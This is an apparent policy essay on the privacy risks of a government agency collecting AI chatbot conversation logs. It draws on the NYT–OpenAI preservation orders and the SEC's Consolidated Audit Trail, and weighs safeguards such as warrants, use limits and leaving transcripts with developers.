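A conversation can still describe a person's whole situation after the name is removed, whereas a stock order without a name contains only a security, a price, a quantity and a time. Suppose a user in a town of 20,000 adults mentions being a nurse, having young twins and going through a divorce. If one adult in 50 is a nurse, the first detail narrows the group to 400 people. If one in 200 of those has young twins, the second narrows it to two. The divorce then probably identifies the user to anyone who knows the town. Software that looks for names, addresses or telephone numbers would not remove any of these details.

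The copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and other publishers are pursuing against OpenAI shows how such records can be drawn into litigation. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts ruled out any retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

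The publishers wanted 120 million conversations to look for copies of their articles. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million, then tried to hand over only the conversations in it that a search had marked as relevant. Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision. OpenAI used software to remove personal identifiers and other private details, such as passwords, and a protective order limits who may read what is left.

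These orders weaken the privacy case for leaving records with developers, because a court can override a developer's promise to delete them. OpenAI's users had no part in the dispute, yet a court stopped the company from deleting their conversations and made it give millions of those conversations to the other side's lawyers.

But the orders don't justify giving an agency more. The publishers received one sample of 20 million conversations, stripped of identifiers, for use in one case. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, an agency that collected everything would receive that many about every three and a half hours. It would also need a code for each user to link their conversations, and people are easier to identify when more of their conversations can be linked.

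A law can at least stop private litigants from using an official log as a shortcut to evidence. Rule 613 and the self-regulatory organizations' plan already bar private litigants and commercial users from using Consolidated Audit Trail data. The SEC proposes to withdraw Rule 613, so it will need to keep those limits in the new rules. An AI log would need the same bar from the start, because otherwise companies suing a developer would ask the agency for its copy.

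### Political use of the records

The SEC asks in its concept release what controls would stop someone at the SEC or an SRO from using the CAT to monitor a person out of "personal, competitive, or political animus".

An official who did this with the CAT could learn what a critic of the government had bought and sold. AI usage records would let the official do much more. If a newspaper published a leaked memo, the official could look for the source, without knowing any names, by searching every conversation for one sentence of the memo. The search might reveal an employee who had asked a chatbot to summarise it the week before. The official could then use the employee's code to find everything else they had asked, including questions about their health or about finding a lawyer.

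Officials could also use the records against developers. The US government has already intervened directly in decisions about releasing models. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back for a time. ARI calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The government may have had good security reasons for both decisions, and neither is evidence that it misused anyone's records. But when officials can hold back a product without clear rules, its developer has a strong reason to keep them happy.

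A complete archive would add to that pressure. Every developer's transcripts contain some alarming behaviour, so an administration could publish the worst examples from a company it disliked and withhold similar ones from a company it favoured. It could also leave the favoured company's records unread, which would do as much harm and which the public would be less likely to notice. ARI argues that penalties must not depend on "political whims" and wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model. Such a procedure would limit what an agency could do with a damaging transcript, but someone would still have to ensure that the agency read every developer's transcripts with equal care.

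### What could restrain an agency

An official who needs a warrant must persuade a judge before reading someone's private records. This normally works because the records belong to someone else, who can refuse to open them without a warrant. If an agency already has every conversation, its staff can search them unless the law specifically requires a warrant for searches of the agency's own database. Warrants also suit inquiries into a known suspect better than searches for unknown ones, such as the hospital fraudster who divided the work among three developers. A workable compromise would let the agency search for patterns in coded records that contain little text, but require a judge's approval to read a conversation or learn who wrote it.

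Transcripts of a developer's internal tests need less protection than customers' conversations. They record the company's own conduct and usually contain no customer's words, so an agency should be able to obtain them with a written demand that the company can challenge in court.

Legislators could also restrict what the log may be used for. They could allow an AI regulator to use it only to investigate dangerous behaviour by models and serious misuse of them, and forbid the regulator to pass records to tax, immigration or police authorities without a court order. The SEC has asked whether it should publish how many people use the CAT and for what purposes, and whether AI could help detect misuse of the CAT. Publishing the number of searches would let outsiders notice a sudden rise, but an independent reviewer would have to examine individual searches to find a single improper one.

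Limits on how an agency may use records are easier to reverse than deletion. A later government could persuade the legislature to permit their use in investigating tax fraud, and the change would apply at once to every conversation the agency still held. The government could not recover conversations that the agency had erased or never received.

Another safeguard is to appoint the operator separately from the officials who decide whether a developer may release a model. The investigators would have to give the operator a reason for each request for records, and the operator would keep a list of the requests. US law limits this separation. The Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful agency from dismissal by the president. An operator outside the executive branch, such as a non-profit with a long contract and no enforcement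 powers, would probably be harder to replace for refusing an improper search. The government could still decline to renew its contract, so the legislature should make the contract longer than one presidential term.

The surest protection is to leave the contents with the developer. An agency could hold deployment records, hashes and a short index of runs, and use on-site queries or sealed copies when it needed more. An official with bad motives who searched the index would find model versions, times and settings, but would have to go to the developer to read a transcript and ask a judge for permission to read a user's words. The list of websites that a customer's agent visited should stay with the developer, not in the index, because it can be nearly as revealing as the conversation.

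If the developer held the records, the agency would get them somewhat more slowly and would have to rely on the developer not to destroy a conversation before the agency asked for it. But someone outside the government would know about each demand and could contest it. Although OpenAI lost most of its argument over the 20 million conversations, it argued in open court, where its users could follow the case. If an agency searched its own database, the people whose conversations it read would probably never find out.
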